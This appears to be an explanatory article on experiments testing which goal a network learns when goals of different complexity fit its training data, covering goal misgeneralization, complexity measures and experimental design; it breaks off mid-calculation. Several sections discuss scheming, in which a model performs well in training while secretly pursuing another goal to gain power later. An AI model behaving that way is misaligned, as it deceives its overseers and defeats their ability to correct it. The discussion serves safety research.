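# Experiments on which goal a network learns when goals of different complexity fit its training data

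## What dispute are these experiments meant to inform?

In experiments on goal simplicity, researchers train a neural network on data that fit two or more goals equally well, then observe which goal it follows where the goals call for different actions. A neural network is a program whose behavior depends on many adjustable values, called parameters. Training adjusts them, usually by stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which makes many small changes, each meant to improve the network's score on some of the training data. The score directly constrains the network's behavior only on those data.

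The usual example comes from CoinRun, a simple video game in which an agent starts at the left of an obstacle course and earns a reward for reaching a coin. In training, the coin is always at the right-hand end of the level, so "get the coin" and "go right" both fit every training episode. Lauro Langosco and colleagues trained an agent this way and then moved the coin. The agent ran to the end of the level without trying to pick it up, according to *Reinforcement Learning Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), a blog post about which goals agents adopt by default.

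Here, an *objective*, or goal, is the outcome that organizes a system's behavior, and observers infer it from what the system does in new situations. For a classifier, a network that sorts inputs into categories, the objective is the rule it applies. If the coin is always at the right end of the level in training, "get the coin" and "go right" are *competing objectives*, meaning that they prescribe the same behavior on all the training data but different behavior elsewhere. Training data on which competing objectives always agree form an *ambiguous training set*. A level with the coin somewhere else is a *separating test*, because the agent's behavior there shows which objective it learned.

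An agent in that level may flounder because of the change, fetch the coin as its designers intended, or clear every obstacle but run past the coin and stop at the far wall. The last outcome is *goal misgeneralization*, in which an agent in a new situation competently pursues a goal that fit the training data but isn't the intended one. This worries safety researchers more than floundering does, because a system that keeps its skills can do a great deal in pursuit of the wrong goal.

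The data cannot choose between competing objectives, so something else must. *Inductive bias* is the name for whatever makes a training method prefer one solution over others that fit the data equally well, and a *simplicity bias* is an inductive bias toward solutions that are simple by some stated measure. The same idea has a form in probabilities. Let the *prior over goals* be the probability that training yields each goal, before anyone counts the evidence of the particular training data. For two goals g₁ and g₂ and training data D, Bayes' rule gives

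P(g₁ | D) / P(g₂ | D) = [P(D | g₁) / P(D | g₂)] × [P(g₁) / P(g₂)].

On an ambiguous training set both goals predict the same behavior, so the first ratio on the right equals 1 and the result depends only on the prior. Real training is not literally an application of Bayes' rule, but the formula shows that the disagreement is about the shape of the prior. CoinRun alone provides little evidence about that shape, because "go right" is arguably the shorter instruction but is also easier to carry out, and an agent can follow it without recognizing a coin.

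### From simple goals to unintended ones

The prior became disputed largely because of an argument about *scheming*, in which a model performs well in training because good performance will help it gain power later. Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, thinks scheming is the likely default. In his 2022 talk *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, he measured a model's simplicity by the length of the code needed to write down the algorithm in its weights. He divided the model into a world model, an optimization procedure, and an objective for that procedure to pursue. He argued that any model that does well on a hard enough task needs much the same world model and procedure, so the differences in code length come from the objective.

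A model with the intended goal built in has to contain a full description of that goal. A model could instead contain a pointer to the goal, such as "whatever this person wants", but the pointer has to be exactly right. A schemer can have any goal that reaches far enough into the future, such as making paperclips or stamps, because it can work out from its world model what its trainers want to see and supply it for the time being. Its description therefore stays about the same length, while the descriptions of the other two models grow with the complexity of the training objective. Once the objective is complex enough, the schemer is the shortest program, and a training method that favors short programs will produce it.

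Hubinger's argument applies only if training arrives at much the same solution whatever happens early on. He gave a separate analysis, with the same pessimistic result, for cases where the final objective depends on the order of training or on chance events during it (*path dependence*). He granted that a schemer has to do extra reasoning on each task, so a bias toward fast computation would count against it, but he doubted that developers could rely on such a bias without making their models generalize worse. He also did not know how many bits separate the schemer from the alternatives, which matters because a gap of ten bits would be manageable but a gap of ten thousand would not.

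The first half of this reasoning does not depend on scheming. If training favors goals with short descriptions, and the goal developers intend has a long one, then any shorter goal that fits the data has an advantage. Small experiments can test this narrower claim. The networks in them cannot scheme, because they have no information about their own training, but the experiments can still show whether the networks learn the shorter of two goals.

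Joe Carlsmith's *Scheming AIs* (2023), a long report from his time at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, examines Hubinger's argument in detail, along with a closely related one called the *counting argument*. In *Arguments for/against scheming that focus on the final properties of the model*, a part of the report also published separately, Carlsmith illustrates the counting argument with an agent that earns reward for gold coins. A schemer can do well with almost any long-range goal, whereas a non-schemer needs a rather specific one: gold coins within the training episode, something that tracks them very closely, or the reward itself. According to the argument, more of the possible well-performing models are therefore schemers, so other things equal we should expect training to select one.

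Carlsmith does not accept the last step as it stands. It assumes that training picks among individual models more or less evenly, and he sees no good reason to believe that. If Bob's town has ten Chinese restaurants for every Mexican one, the ratio is a poor guide to where Bob ate when nobody knows which food he likes. Large ratios may also matter less than they seem to. Suppose schemer-like goals outnumber the others by 2¹⁰⁰ to 1, and each step of gradient descent can halve the number of candidates. A hundred extra steps would then offset the ratio, which is not many in a large training run. He still accepts a "hazy" version of the argument, in which scheming deserves real weight because so many different goals lead to it, until someone gives a reason to rule it out. He put the overall probability of scheming in advanced, goal-directed models trained with standard methods at about 25 percent.

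Carlsmith puts less weight on simplicity. In *Simplicity arguments for scheming*, he grants that a simpler goal might free parameters for other work and so raise the reward, and that SGD might favor simple functions regardless of reward. But a capable model needs concepts such as honesty and reward in its world model whatever its goal is, so pursuing one concept rather than another may take very little extra capacity (by his rough figures, a minute fraction of a large model's total). He also points out that if SGD selects very strongly for the simplest long-term goal, and the path of training doesn't matter, then a model trained only on gold coins might end up pursuing hydrogen, if hydrogen is the simplest thing to pursue. Carlsmith finds this hard to believe, and most accounts of scheming assume a goal with some connection to the training data. The arguments often switch between two different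 hypotheses, that training strongly favors simple goals and that it favors goals related to whatever was prominent in the training data.

### The objection from generalization

In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024), Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope criticized this style of reasoning by applying it to a question with a known answer, whether trained networks generalize. Networks that generalize must implement fairly specific functions, while networks that only memorize their training data can do almost anything on new inputs. There are therefore "more" memorizers, so by this reasoning training should produce them, yet in practice trained networks often generalize.

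Belrose and Pope use the example of adding four-digit numbers. There are 100 million possible pairs of inputs and 19,999 possible sums, so 19,999 raised to the power of 100,000,000 − 992 different functions agree with a training set of 992 problems. Virtually all of them give wrong answers elsewhere. Yet networks trained on those problems generalize to new ones, even though training can also reach bad solutions. Belrose and Pope cite work by Tom Goldstein and colleagues, who deliberately trained networks to fit the training data almost perfectly but do no better than chance on fresh data. These networks are close in parameter space to the one that ordinary SGD finds, which scored 98.5 percent on fresh data in the case shown.

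Belrose and Pope argue that the fault lies in the principle of indifference, the rule that one should give every outcome equal probability absent a reason to favor some. The rule yields different answers depending on how one divides up the outcomes. *Counting arguments in AI safety*, a May 2026 post on the same dispute, illustrates this with Bertrand's paradox. The problem is to find the probability that a random chord of a circle is longer than the side of an equilateral triangle inscribed in the circle. The probability is 1/3 if "random" means picking two endpoints on the circumference, 1/2 if it means picking the chord's midpoint along a radius, and 1/4 if it means picking the midpoint anywhere inside the disk. The problem has no answer until one specifies how the chord is chosen, and the post concludes that people should study the process that selects an AI's goals before they count the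 goals.

Belrose and Pope make two objections about simplicity. The first is that the word is ambiguous, and on one natural reading uninformative. If a description language gives short codes to likely hypotheses, then "simple" just means "likely", and nobody can use it to find out what is likely. The second is another parody, in which a memorizing network is simpler because it can output a constant everywhere outside the training set. This objection is weaker. Carlsmith remarked in his response that a function that fits the training sums and then switches to a constant has to specify where to switch. It is hard to see why its description would be shorter than the rule for adding.

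Steven Byrnes, replying under the essay, went further and argued that the counting and simplicity arguments are two forms of the same argument. For example, suppose n bits specify a network and a goal requires fixed values for k of them. The other n − k bits can take any value, so 2ⁿ⁻ᵏ settings produce that goal. A goal that requires ten fewer bits has 1,024 times as many settings. Counting this way does predict that networks learn to add, because the rule for addition is far shorter than a table of arbitrary sums.

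If Byrnes is right, the addition example defeats only a naive count that treats all functions alike. The simplicity argument survives, or at least depends on the facts about training. Success on new data of the familiar kind does not establish those facts. An agent that goes right and an agent that gets the coin both do well on new levels as long as the coin stays at the end, so their success does not show which rule training tends to produce, which is the question in dispute. Belrose and Pope think the known biases of neural networks make scheming less likely, and put its probability at perhaps 0.1 percent or less. That is less than a hundredth of Carlsmith's figure (though his has more conditions attached), and much of the difference comes from different guesses about inductive bias.

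### The proposal to test it

Before most of this exchange, Hubinger (2019) proposed an experiment in *Concrete experiments in inner alignment*. The experimenter would train a reinforcement-learning agent, which learns from rewards, in an environment where several simple and obvious objectives explain the reward equally well. The experimenter would then test the agent where those objectives call for different behavior, and look for cases in which it skillfully pursues a stand-in, or *proxy*, at the expense of the true reward. Hubinger suggested repeating this with different inductive biases and network capacities to see whether the favored proxy changes.

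Later that month Hubinger guessed that models would gravitate toward proxies that are easier to optimize for and simpler to specify in terms of the model's input data. A good environment would therefore include some proxies with these properties and some without. A goal can have one property and lack the other, since it may be short to state but very hard to achieve. Simplicity in terms of the input also differs from code length, the measure in his later argument about schemers. A patch of green on the screen is simple for a network that takes pixels as input, however long its description in a programming language. Hubinger also worried that the result could be trivial. If an experimenter sets up two reward functions to match exactly in training, it is no surprise when the agent follows the wrong one, so he wanted environments natural enough for the ambiguity to arise without contrivance.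 But the experimenter also needs to know in advance which proxies are available and how complex each one is, which is harder in a natural environment.

In 2022, *Reinforcement Learning Goal Misgeneralization* asked whether training contains an implicit Occam's razor. It conjectured that it does and proposed training a few hundred networks from random starting points to find out, but said there was no time to do so. Carlsmith asked the question most directly in *Empirical work that might shed light on scheming*, the closing section of his report, where he asked whether models in studies of goal misgeneralization tend to learn simpler proxies over more complex ones. He added that researchers would need some independent understanding of what "simpler" means. Otherwise, an experimenter could label whichever goal the network learned as the simple one, and the finding would be as empty as Belrose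 and Pope say the argument is.

Rohin Shah, then a researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley, thought in 2019 that studying which objective a network learns was not worth much effort. He had drafted a similar demonstration himself and wanted to see one. But he argued that there are so many objectives a network could learn that ordinary training will almost inevitably produce a wrong one, and that knowing which one does not help much. He also did not expect this knowledge to help anyone locate an objective inside a network, though he allowed that such work might turn up something nobody had foreseen.

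Hubinger had already given the main reason on the other side, which is that knowing which proxies models tend to adopt tells researchers which failures to expect and how to push training away from them. A developer who knows that agents tend to learn "go right" can move the coin in some of the training levels, but knowing only that something will go wrong doesn't tell them what to vary. *Sticky goals*, a later proposal for an experiment, explicitly aims to understand inductive biases well enough to predict deceptive alignment. The simplicity argument needs a premise about those biases that an experiment could undermine. Wrong goals also differ in how much harm they do, and an agent that runs to a wall is much less harmful than Hubinger's schemer.

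Shah's objection is strongest when there are too many possible goals to list, as there may well be for a large model in a rich environment. But he calls a wrong goal nearly inevitable because there are so many possible goals, which is itself a counting argument. The strength of that argument depends on how unevenly training distributes probability over those goals.

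## How can the complexity of a goal be measured before training?

To test whether training favors simple goals, an experimenter has to rank the goals by complexity before seeing which one the network learns. The most general measure is *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest program that produces a given object. Hubinger measures a model's complexity in a similar way, by the length of the code for its algorithm. Experimenters can't use Kolmogorov complexity directly in small experiments, so they use substitutes, which often rank the same two goals differently.

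### Kolmogorov complexity and its constant

Kolmogorov complexity applies to strings of symbols, so the goal has to become a string first. For a rule that sorts inputs into two classes, one can list every possible input in a fixed order and write down the rule's answer, 0 or 1, for each. A rule on seven bits then becomes a string of 2⁷ = 128 digits, called its truth table. Let U be a universal machine, meaning one that can run any program. The complexity of a string x is

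K_U(x) = min { |p| : U(p) = x },

where |p| is the length of the program p in bits. A million repetitions of "01" have low complexity, and so do the first ten billion digits of π, since a short formula generates them. Such strings are rare. Bédard (2025), in *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory*, shows by counting the available short programs that more than three quarters of all strings of a given length cannot be shortened by more than two bits.

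The definition depends on the machine U, and a different programming language gives different lengths. The *invariance theorem* limits the difference. For any two suitable universal machines U and V there is a constant c, which depends on the machines but not on the string, such that for every x

|K_U(x) − K_V(x)| ≤ c.

To prove this, suppose q is the shortest program that produces x on V. Because U is universal, it can run V's programs once it has a translator, so the translator followed by q is a program for x on U. The shortest program for x on U is therefore longer than q by at most the length of the translator. The same argument works in the other direction, and c is the length of the longer translator. If U runs Python and V runs LISP, the translators are a LISP interpreter written in Python and a Python interpreter written in LISP.

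The constant hardly matters for long strings. In 1965 Andrei Kolmogorov, one of the theory's founders, guessed that complexities measured on different reasonable machines would differ by hundreds of bits rather than tens of thousands. The complexity of *War and Peace* would then be practically the same on any of them (Ferbus-Zanda and Grigorieff, 2004, *Is Randomness "native" to Computer Science?*).

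Toy goals have such short descriptions that the choice of language can change which one counts as simpler. Suppose that "go right" takes 20 bits in one language and "get the coin" takes 26. In a second language, which has a built-in instruction for picking things up, they take 27 and 22 bits. Neither length changes by more than seven bits, so the invariance theorem holds with c = 7, but the ranking reverses. In general, one goal's complexity can rise by c while the other's falls by c, so the theorem guarantees the same ranking in both languages only when the gap is larger than 2c.

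Real translators are much longer than seven bits. One entry in the IOCCC, a contest for deliberately obscure C programs, is an interpreter for binary lambda calculus, a language in which programs are extremely short. The interpreter is 650 bytes of C, or 5,200 bits long. An interpreter written in binary lambda calculus itself is 232 bits long, still longer than the truth table of a seven-bit rule.

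Romano, Sigman and Figueira (2013), in *LT^2C^2*, call the dependence of complexity on the choice of machine a fundamental problem for short sequences, and note that for any given string there is some machine on which it has minimal complexity. *Towards a stable definition of Kolmogorov-Chaitin complexity* (2008) describes how to build such a machine by adding one exception to an ordinary universal machine. When the altered machine receives a certain very short program, it behaves as if it had received the long program for the chosen string. It is still universal, so an experimenter who picks the machine after seeing the result can make any goal come out simplest.

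The same difficulty affects the argument about schemers. Carlsmith notes that discussions of code length usually dismiss the constant, and he is not sure this is justified. Hubinger could not rule out that only about ten bits separate a schemer from the alternatives. If the gap is that small, the choice of language could decide which model counts as simpler.

Kolmogorov complexity is also uncomputable. Bédard gives the standard proof by contradiction. If some program computed K, a second program could use it to go through all strings in order and print the first one whose complexity exceeds a number B. The second program consists of some fixed code plus the number B, which takes roughly 2 log₂ B bits to write down. For large B this total is far less than B bits, which contradicts the fact that no program that short can print the string. In practice, finding a short program for a goal gives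 an upper bound on the goal's complexity, but no general method can establish that no shorter program exists.

### What the usable substitutes count

The most direct substitute is program length in a small language that the experimenter states in advance. Romano and colleagues built one with two instructions, one to print a digit and one to repeat part of the program a given number of times. Each printed digit adds 1 to the program's length, and each repetition adds a little. The string 1001001001 has length 10 if written out in full and 4.5 as "three times 100, then 1". The shortest program, with length 3.8, prints a 1 and then three times "two 0s and a 1". Because the language is so simple, a computer can quickly find the shortest program for any string, but the language cannot express most patterns. For example, it has no arithmetic, so the first forty binary digits of π count as complex.

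*Lempel-Ziv complexity* doesn't require a specially designed language. The method, which underlies common file compressors, reads a string from left to right and divides it into phrases, each of which copies an earlier passage and adds one new symbol. A repetitive string needs few phrases. To apply the method to a rule, one compresses its truth table. According to *Calculating Kolmogorov Complexity from the Output Frequency Distributions of Small Turing Machines* (2012), such estimates are better for long strings than for short ones, because the count should include the decompression instructions, which take up most of a short file. The result also depends on the order in which the inputs are listed, which the rule doesn't determine.

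Other measures are based on the shape of a rule. If the inputs are points in space, one can count the straight pieces in the *decision boundary*, the surface that separates the two classes. The simplest boundary has one piece. If the two classes alternate in five parallel bands, the boundary has four. This count suits most networks, because they are built from piecewise linear units.

For rules on bits, the *sensitivity* at an input is the number of single bits that change the answer when flipped. One can report the maximum or the average over all inputs. A rule that depends only on the first bit has sensitivity 1 everywhere. In ordinary arithmetic, every rule on n bits equals exactly one polynomial in which no variable appears squared. The rule's *polynomial degree* is the largest number of variables multiplied together in any term of that polynomial. "Both bits are 1" is x₁x₂, and "exactly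 one of the bits is 1" is x₁ + x₂ − 2x₁x₂, so both have degree 2. A rule of low degree is a sum of contributions from small groups of bits.

### Prequential code length

*Prequential code length* measures how much information a particular learner needs to learn the rule. Suppose a sender and a receiver both have the inputs x₁, …, x_N and the same learning algorithm, and the sender wants to transmit the labels y₁, …, y_N in as few bits as possible. An efficient code uses about −log₂ p bits for an outcome to which it gives probability p, so a fifty-fifty guess takes one bit and a confident correct prediction takes almost none.

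Both parties begin with the same untrained model. The sender encodes the first label using that model's prediction. Both then train on the first example, which leaves them with the same improved model, and the sender uses it to encode the second label. They continue in this way to the end, and the total cost is

L_preq = Σᵢ −log₂ pᵢ(yᵢ | xᵢ), with i running from 1 to N,

where pᵢ is the model trained on the first i − 1 examples. On a plot of the model's error, in bits, against the number of examples it has seen, this sum is the area under the learning curve.

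The receiver now has the labels and can train the final model p_N without further help, so the message has in effect delivered both. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, separate the two by subtracting what the labels would have cost if the receiver had held the final model from the start:

L(p_N) ≈ Σᵢ [ −log₂ pᵢ(yᵢ | xᵢ) + log₂ p_N(yᵢ | xᵢ) ].

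One measure of a goal's complexity is the area between the learning curve, in bits of loss per example, and its final level. With binary labels, a learner that guesses blindly on 40 examples and then gets everything right has an area of 40 bits, while one that learns the rule after 10 examples has an area of 10 bits. Subtracting the final level removes the loss caused by label noise that no model could predict.

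Computing the sum exactly would mean retraining the network after every example. Marty and colleagues instead retrain at a few dataset sizes, spaced increasingly far apart, and use each model to encode all the examples up to the next size. The estimate is good only if there is enough data for the network to finish learning. It is also specific to the architecture and optimizer used, because changing either one changes the learning curve on the same rule.

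### A worked example: parity against majority

Two rules on seven-bit inputs show how much measures of complexity can disagree. *Parity* answers 1 if the number of ones is odd. *Majority* answers 1 if at least four of the bits are ones. The rules agree on 44 of the 128 possible inputs, so an experimenter could train a network on those 44 and use the other 84 to test which rule it learned. The experimenter must decide which rule is simpler before predicting which one a network with a simplicity bias would learn.

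Parity and majority can be computed by very similar programs. The number of ones in the input is between 0 and 7, so it can be written with three binary digits. The last digit gives parity and the first gives majority. In Python, parity is `sum(x)%2` and majority is `sum(x)>3`, which are both eight characters long. In a language of two-input logic gates that includes "exclusive or" (true when exactly one input is true), parity takes six gates, while the usual adding circuit for majority takes eighteen. In a language whose basic operation is to compare a weighted sum with a threshold, majority takes one instruction and parity takes several.

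| Measure | Parity | Majority |
|---|---|---|
| Characters of Python | 8 | 8 |
| Logic gates, with "exclusive or" | 6 | 18 (usual design) |
| Lempel-Ziv phrases, inputs in numerical order | 13 | 10 |
| Parallel cuts needed to separate the classes | 7 | 1 |
| Maximum sensitivity | 7 | 4 |
| Average sensitivity | 7 | 2.19 |
| Polynomial degree | 7 | 7 |

Sensitivity separates the rules most clearly. Flipping any bit of any input changes its parity, so parity has the highest sensitivity possible for a seven-bit rule at every input. Majority has sensitivity four when the input has three or four ones, because flipping any of the four bits in the majority changes the result. It has sensitivity zero at the other 58 inputs.

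Parity and majority on seven bits have the same polynomial degree, but their polynomials are very different. When the two bit values are written as +1 and −1, the squares of the coefficients add up to 1 for any rule. For parity, the whole sum comes from one term, the product of all seven variables, while for majority, 68 percent of it comes from the seven single-variable terms. Any one bit is therefore some evidence about the majority, but predicting parity better than chance requires all seven.

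The Lempel-Ziv figures are close, and the order of the inputs can change them a lot. If each input differs from the previous one by a single bit, parity's table alternates between 0 and 1 and takes only three phrases, fewer than majority takes in that order. If the inputs are instead sorted by how many ones they contain, majority's table is 64 zeros followed by 64 ones, which also takes three phrases, and parity takes more.

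The table omits prequential code length because its value depends on the learner. A learner that assumes the rule is the parity of some subset of the bits, and gives each of the 128 subsets equal probability, needs exactly seven bits in total to learn parity. A learner that assumes similar inputs have similar labels does very badly on parity, because flipping any single bit of an input reverses its parity. The same assumption works well for majority, except on inputs with nearly equal numbers of ones and zeros.

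A network that learned majority rather than parity would show a bias toward low sensitivity. This result would not be evidence that training favors short programs, because the Python programs for the two are equally long and the circuit for parity is shorter.

### Three senses of "simple", and a circularity

Carlsmith distinguishes three meanings of simplicity for a network's algorithm. *Re-writing simplicity*, Hubinger's notion, measures the algorithm's length when rewritten in a language such as Python. It assumes that the network implements something more abstract than its list of weights, since otherwise rewriting would only copy the list. *Parameter simplicity* measures how many parameters the network uses to encode the algorithm. Carlsmith mostly prefers this notion because it doesn't depend on an arbitrary outside language and it concerns a resource that is actually limited during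 training. *Trivial simplicity* is just high prior probability. If a thousand townspeople are equally likely to be the murderer, "a man did it" is simpler in this sense than "a man with brown hair and a dog did it" because it takes less evidence to establish.

Program length and Lempel-Ziv complexity are attempts to measure complexity in the first sense. In *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?*, Scimeca, Oh and colleagues (2021) estimated complexity in the second sense by looking for the smallest network that could learn to sort images of simple shapes by one property. They varied the width of a standard image network, ResNet20, and required fewer than 1 percent errors on the training set. Sorting by color took 1,200 parameters, by size 4,600 and by shape 17,600. Even their largest network, with 273,000 parameters, did not learn to sort by orientation. Sensitivity and the number of linear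 pieces fit neither sense well, because they describe how a rule's answers vary across inputs, not how the rule is encoded.

Carlsmith uses the term "simplicity realism" for the assumption that all these measures imperfectly track a single underlying quantity. He doesn't make this assumption. He has the impression that different measures often agree, but they don't agree on parity and majority.

Trivial simplicity would make the finding that training favors simple goals true by definition, which is the circularity Belrose and Pope objected to. Carlsmith suspects that the Levin bound, a well-known theoretical result, has this flaw. It states that randomly chosen parameters implement a function f with probability at most about 2^(−K(f)), up to a constant factor that depends on the network. But for any probability distribution, one can devise a code that gives likely functions short names, so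 a bound of this kind would hold for any network. Carlsmith reports that Chris Mingard, who works on simplicity bias, considers the result non-trivial, but Carlsmith admits that he does not see why. He finds experiments that measure functions by Lempel-Ziv complexity more informative, since the experimenter can compute this measure without knowing anything about the network.

Prequential code length is more prone to this problem, because a rule has a short code when the learner picks it up from few examples. If an experimenter computes the code length with a network and then reports that the same network prefers rules with short codes, this is close to reporting that the network first learns the rules it learns quickly.

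Marty and colleagues' prediction is not quite empty, though, because it could have failed. They measure each feature by itself, on data in which they have shuffled everything else so that only that feature predicts the label. They then train on different data in which the features compete, and a feature that is quick to learn in isolation could still lose. They also predict how much data it takes before the preference switches, which does not follow from learning speed alone. The parameter counts of Scimeca and colleagues are in a similar position, since they come from the same kind of network as some of those whose choices they are meant to explain.

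Such a result supports a claim about ease of learning. The argument about schemers also requires that goals with short descriptions be easy to learn, which has to be checked with a measure of complexity that does not involve the network. As a precaution, the experimenter can publish the description language and the resulting ranking of goals before training begins. The experimenter can also include pairs of goals that the measures rank differently, to see which measure predicts the network's choices.

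### The goal, the policy and the perception

A measure must also specify whether it applies to the goal or to the behavior the goal calls for. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (Abel and Ho, 2026) gives the example of running the Boston Marathon. The goal takes a few words to state, but the behavior includes months of training, a sensible diet and turning up at the starting line on the right day. All of that behavior may change when the runner learns something new about injuries, while the goal stays the same. A *policy* is a rule that gives an action for every situation, and a short goal can demand a very long policy. For example, if an agent faces a new maze in every episode and its goal is "Reach the exit", its policy has to produce the right turn at every junction of every maze. Conversely, "Press the red button on even-numbered levels, the blue one on odd levels, and the green one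 on every tenth" is a longer goal, but an agent standing in front of the buttons can carry it out in one move.

The maze policy has a short description in Kolmogorov's sense, because a program can contain the goal, a description of how mazes work and a general search procedure, and compute each move when it needs it. But the search may be slow, and Kolmogorov's definition ignores running time. Ferbus-Zanda and Grigorieff mention a variant due to Leonid Levin that adds the logarithm of the running time to the program's length. A network that does a fixed amount of computation per move cannot search for long, so it may have to store in its parameters what a slower program would compute. A goal with a short description can therefore require many parameters. Carlsmith raises a similar doubt about schemers. Hubinger's comparison assumes that models differ only in their goals, but a schemer's reasoning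 about when to cooperate and when to defect might take extra parameters as well as extra time.

A goal also refers to things that the network has to recognize. *Conditional complexity*, written K(x | y), is the length of the shortest program that produces x when it receives y for free. Up to a small correction, the complexity of a detector and a rule together is

K(detector, rule) ≈ K(detector) + K(rule | detector).

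"Sort by color" and "sort by orientation" are equally short rules once a network has a detector for the relevant property. The detectors themselves differ in complexity, and this difference accounts for almost all of the gap between 1,200 parameters and more than 273,000 that Scimeca and colleagues measured. A detector's complexity reflects the property's *salience*, the ease with which a network picks it up from raw input. That complexity is close to zero if the inputs are symbols that name each property directly. It is also lower for a large pretrained model, which already has most of the concepts that a goal might involve.

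The same goal can also have several descriptions. In an example from Abel and Ho, "eat out less" and "cook at home more" describe nearly the same behavior. In reinforcement learning, doubling every reward leaves the best policy unchanged, and so does adding certain bonuses for partial progress, if the agent loses the bonus when it loses the progress. The length of the reward code in an experiment is therefore only an upper bound on the goal's complexity, and a fair comparison uses the shortest equivalent description of each goal. Abel and Ho remark that formal accounts of goals have so far made little use of description length.

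## How is such an experiment set up and read?

The experimenter chooses two or more objectives and assigns each a complexity using a stated measure. The experimenter then builds an ambiguous training set and trains many networks on it, each from its own *random seed*, a number that determines the network's starting parameters and the other chance events in training. After checking that each network is still competent in new situations, the experimenter runs separating tests to see which objective it follows. The share of networks that follow each objective is an estimate of the prior over goals for that kind of network and training. Most of the work is making sure that the share is explained by complexity and not by some other difference between the objectives.

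### When is a training set ambiguous?

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, give a formal definition. They represent an objective by a utility function, which assigns a number to each outcome, and training by a set S of distributions over situations. Training is ambiguous between two utility functions U and Ũ if the same policies are optimal for both on every training distribution:

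argmax_π E[U | π, σ] = argmax_π E[Ũ | π, σ] for every σ in S,

where E[U | π, σ] is the average utility that policy π earns under distribution σ. The ambiguity matters only if the two functions *substantially diverge*, meaning that on some other distribution every policy that maximizes Ũ does very badly by U. Friedl and colleagues prove that if both conditions hold, and training may return any agent that is optimal on S, then it may return one that pursues Ũ elsewhere. The proof shows that this can happen. How often it happens depends on inductive bias, which the experiment measures.

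The definition compares optimal policies, but agents make mistakes during training, and those mistakes can reveal which goal is rewarded. An agent that aims for the far wall but sometimes jumps over the coin on the way loses reward, so training pushes it toward the coin. A stricter design gives both goals the same reward for every possible sequence of actions in training.

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) calls a game level *non-distinguishing* if every policy that is optimal for the proxy is also optimal for the true goal. The converse need not hold. In one of the paper's gridworlds (games on a grid of squares), a mouse looks for cheese that is usually in the top left corner of a maze, so "go to the corner" is a proxy for "go to the cheese". Moving the cheese usually makes the level a separating test, but not if the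 only path to the corner runs through the cheese, because a mouse heading for the corner then gets the cheese on the way. The experimenter should therefore compute which behavior is optimal for each objective in every test level.

A few separating cases in the training data can undo the ambiguity. In another of these gridworlds, the proxy was a dish that usually had the cheese on it. Ordinary training produced agents that went for the cheese once the two were in different places in about 1 percent of the training levels. In *Learning Which Features Matter*, Warstadt, Zhang and colleagues (2020) used this effect to study language models. They replaced 0.1, 0.3 or 1 percent of an ambiguous training set with separating cases and recorded how many it took to change the model's choice. That number indicates how strongly a model prefers a rule, even when two models choose the same rule on fully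 ambiguous data.

### Scoring with two cues and three classes

Scimeca and colleagues devised a simple scoring rule for classifiers. Suppose each picture has one of three colors and one of three shapes, which makes nine combinations. In training, color 1 always comes with shape 1, color 2 with shape 2 and color 3 with shape 3, and the correct answer is that number. The other six combinations are separating tests. To score a network f on color, the experimenter takes color as the correct answer for all nine combinations and averages the network's accuracy. The score for shape uses the same pictures with shape as the correct answer:

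score(color) = (1/9) Σᵢⱼ P[ f(xᵢⱼ) = i ],  score(shape) = (1/9) Σᵢⱼ P[ f(xᵢⱼ) = j ],

where xᵢⱼ is a picture with color i and shape j. A network that follows color perfectly scores 9/9 on color. On shape it is right only for the three combinations where the cues agree, so it scores 3/9, or 1/3. With L classes, a network that follows one cue perfectly scores 1/L on every other cue.

| Network's behavior | Color score | Shape score | Accuracy where the cues agree |
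|---|---|---|---|
| Always follows color | 1 | 1/3 | 1 |
| Always follows shape | 1/3 | 1 | 1 |
| Follows color in half the conflicts, shape in the rest | 2/3 | 2/3 | 1 |
| Gives the remaining class whenever the cues conflict | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1 |
| Guesses at random | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |

A network that guesses gets the same two scores as one that has learned some other strange rule, so the experimenter also needs to measure accuracy on examples where the cues agree. Using three classes also helps, because with only two, any answer that contradicts color must match shape, and a network that uses neither cue looks like one that uses both.

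Warstadt and colleagues summarize the result as one number, the correlation between the network's answers and one of the two rules on tests where the rules disagree. It is 1 if the network always follows that rule and −1 if it always follows the other. A score of 0 can come from following each rule half the time or from guessing.

Experimenters usually test an agent's goal by recording which of two objects it reaches first. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, tested maze agents on all 276 pairs of 24 objects, with 100 episodes per pair. They also recorded how often time ran out before the agent reached either object. If an experimenter drops those episodes, an agent that usually wanders aimlessly can appear to have a firm preference.

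### A worked design

The following design and its results are invented for illustration. An agent moves one square at a time in an open room of nine by nine squares. The room contains several objects, each red or blue, striped or plain, small or large, and round or square. The agent receives each property as a separate 0 or 1, so no property is harder to see than another. Touching any object ends the episode, but only the correct object gives a reward.

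Every goal has the form "touch an object that meets this condition", and the experimenter writes the conditions in a small language. A single test such as "red" takes 4 bits, one to mark it as a test and three to pick one of the eight property values. Joining two conditions takes 2 more bits, one to mark a connective and one to choose between "and" and "or". "Striped and small" is therefore 2 + 4 + 4 = 10 bits long.

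Each training room has four objects. The correct one is red, striped and small. The other three are blue: one is striped and large, one is plain and small, and one is plain and large. Each object's shape (round or square) and position vary at random. "Red" and "striped and small" pick out the same object in every training room, so both goals give the same reward for every sequence of moves.

The striped, large blue object keeps "striped" alone from fitting the data, and the plain, small blue one keeps "small" alone from fitting it. If either object were missing, the 10-bit goal would have a 4-bit competitor that matches it in many tests, and the experimenter might mistake one for the other.

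In a separating test, the room contains a blue object that is striped and small and a red object that is not both, placed at equal distances on opposite sides of the agent. An agent with the goal "red" goes to the red object, and an agent with the goal "striped and small" goes to the blue one.

The experimenter checks capability in rooms with unfamiliar walls but familiar objects, where both goals still lead to the same behavior. If an agent fails in these rooms, its skills have not carried over to new surroundings, so its choices in tests where the goals disagree are weak evidence about its goal. Warstadt and colleagues included the same kind of check, using sentences that were built from new templates and for which both rules gave the same answer.

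Suppose the experimenter trains 100 agents, all of them pass, and 70 go for the red object. If each seed is an independent draw, the standard error of the share is

√(0.7 × 0.3 / 100) ≈ 0.046,

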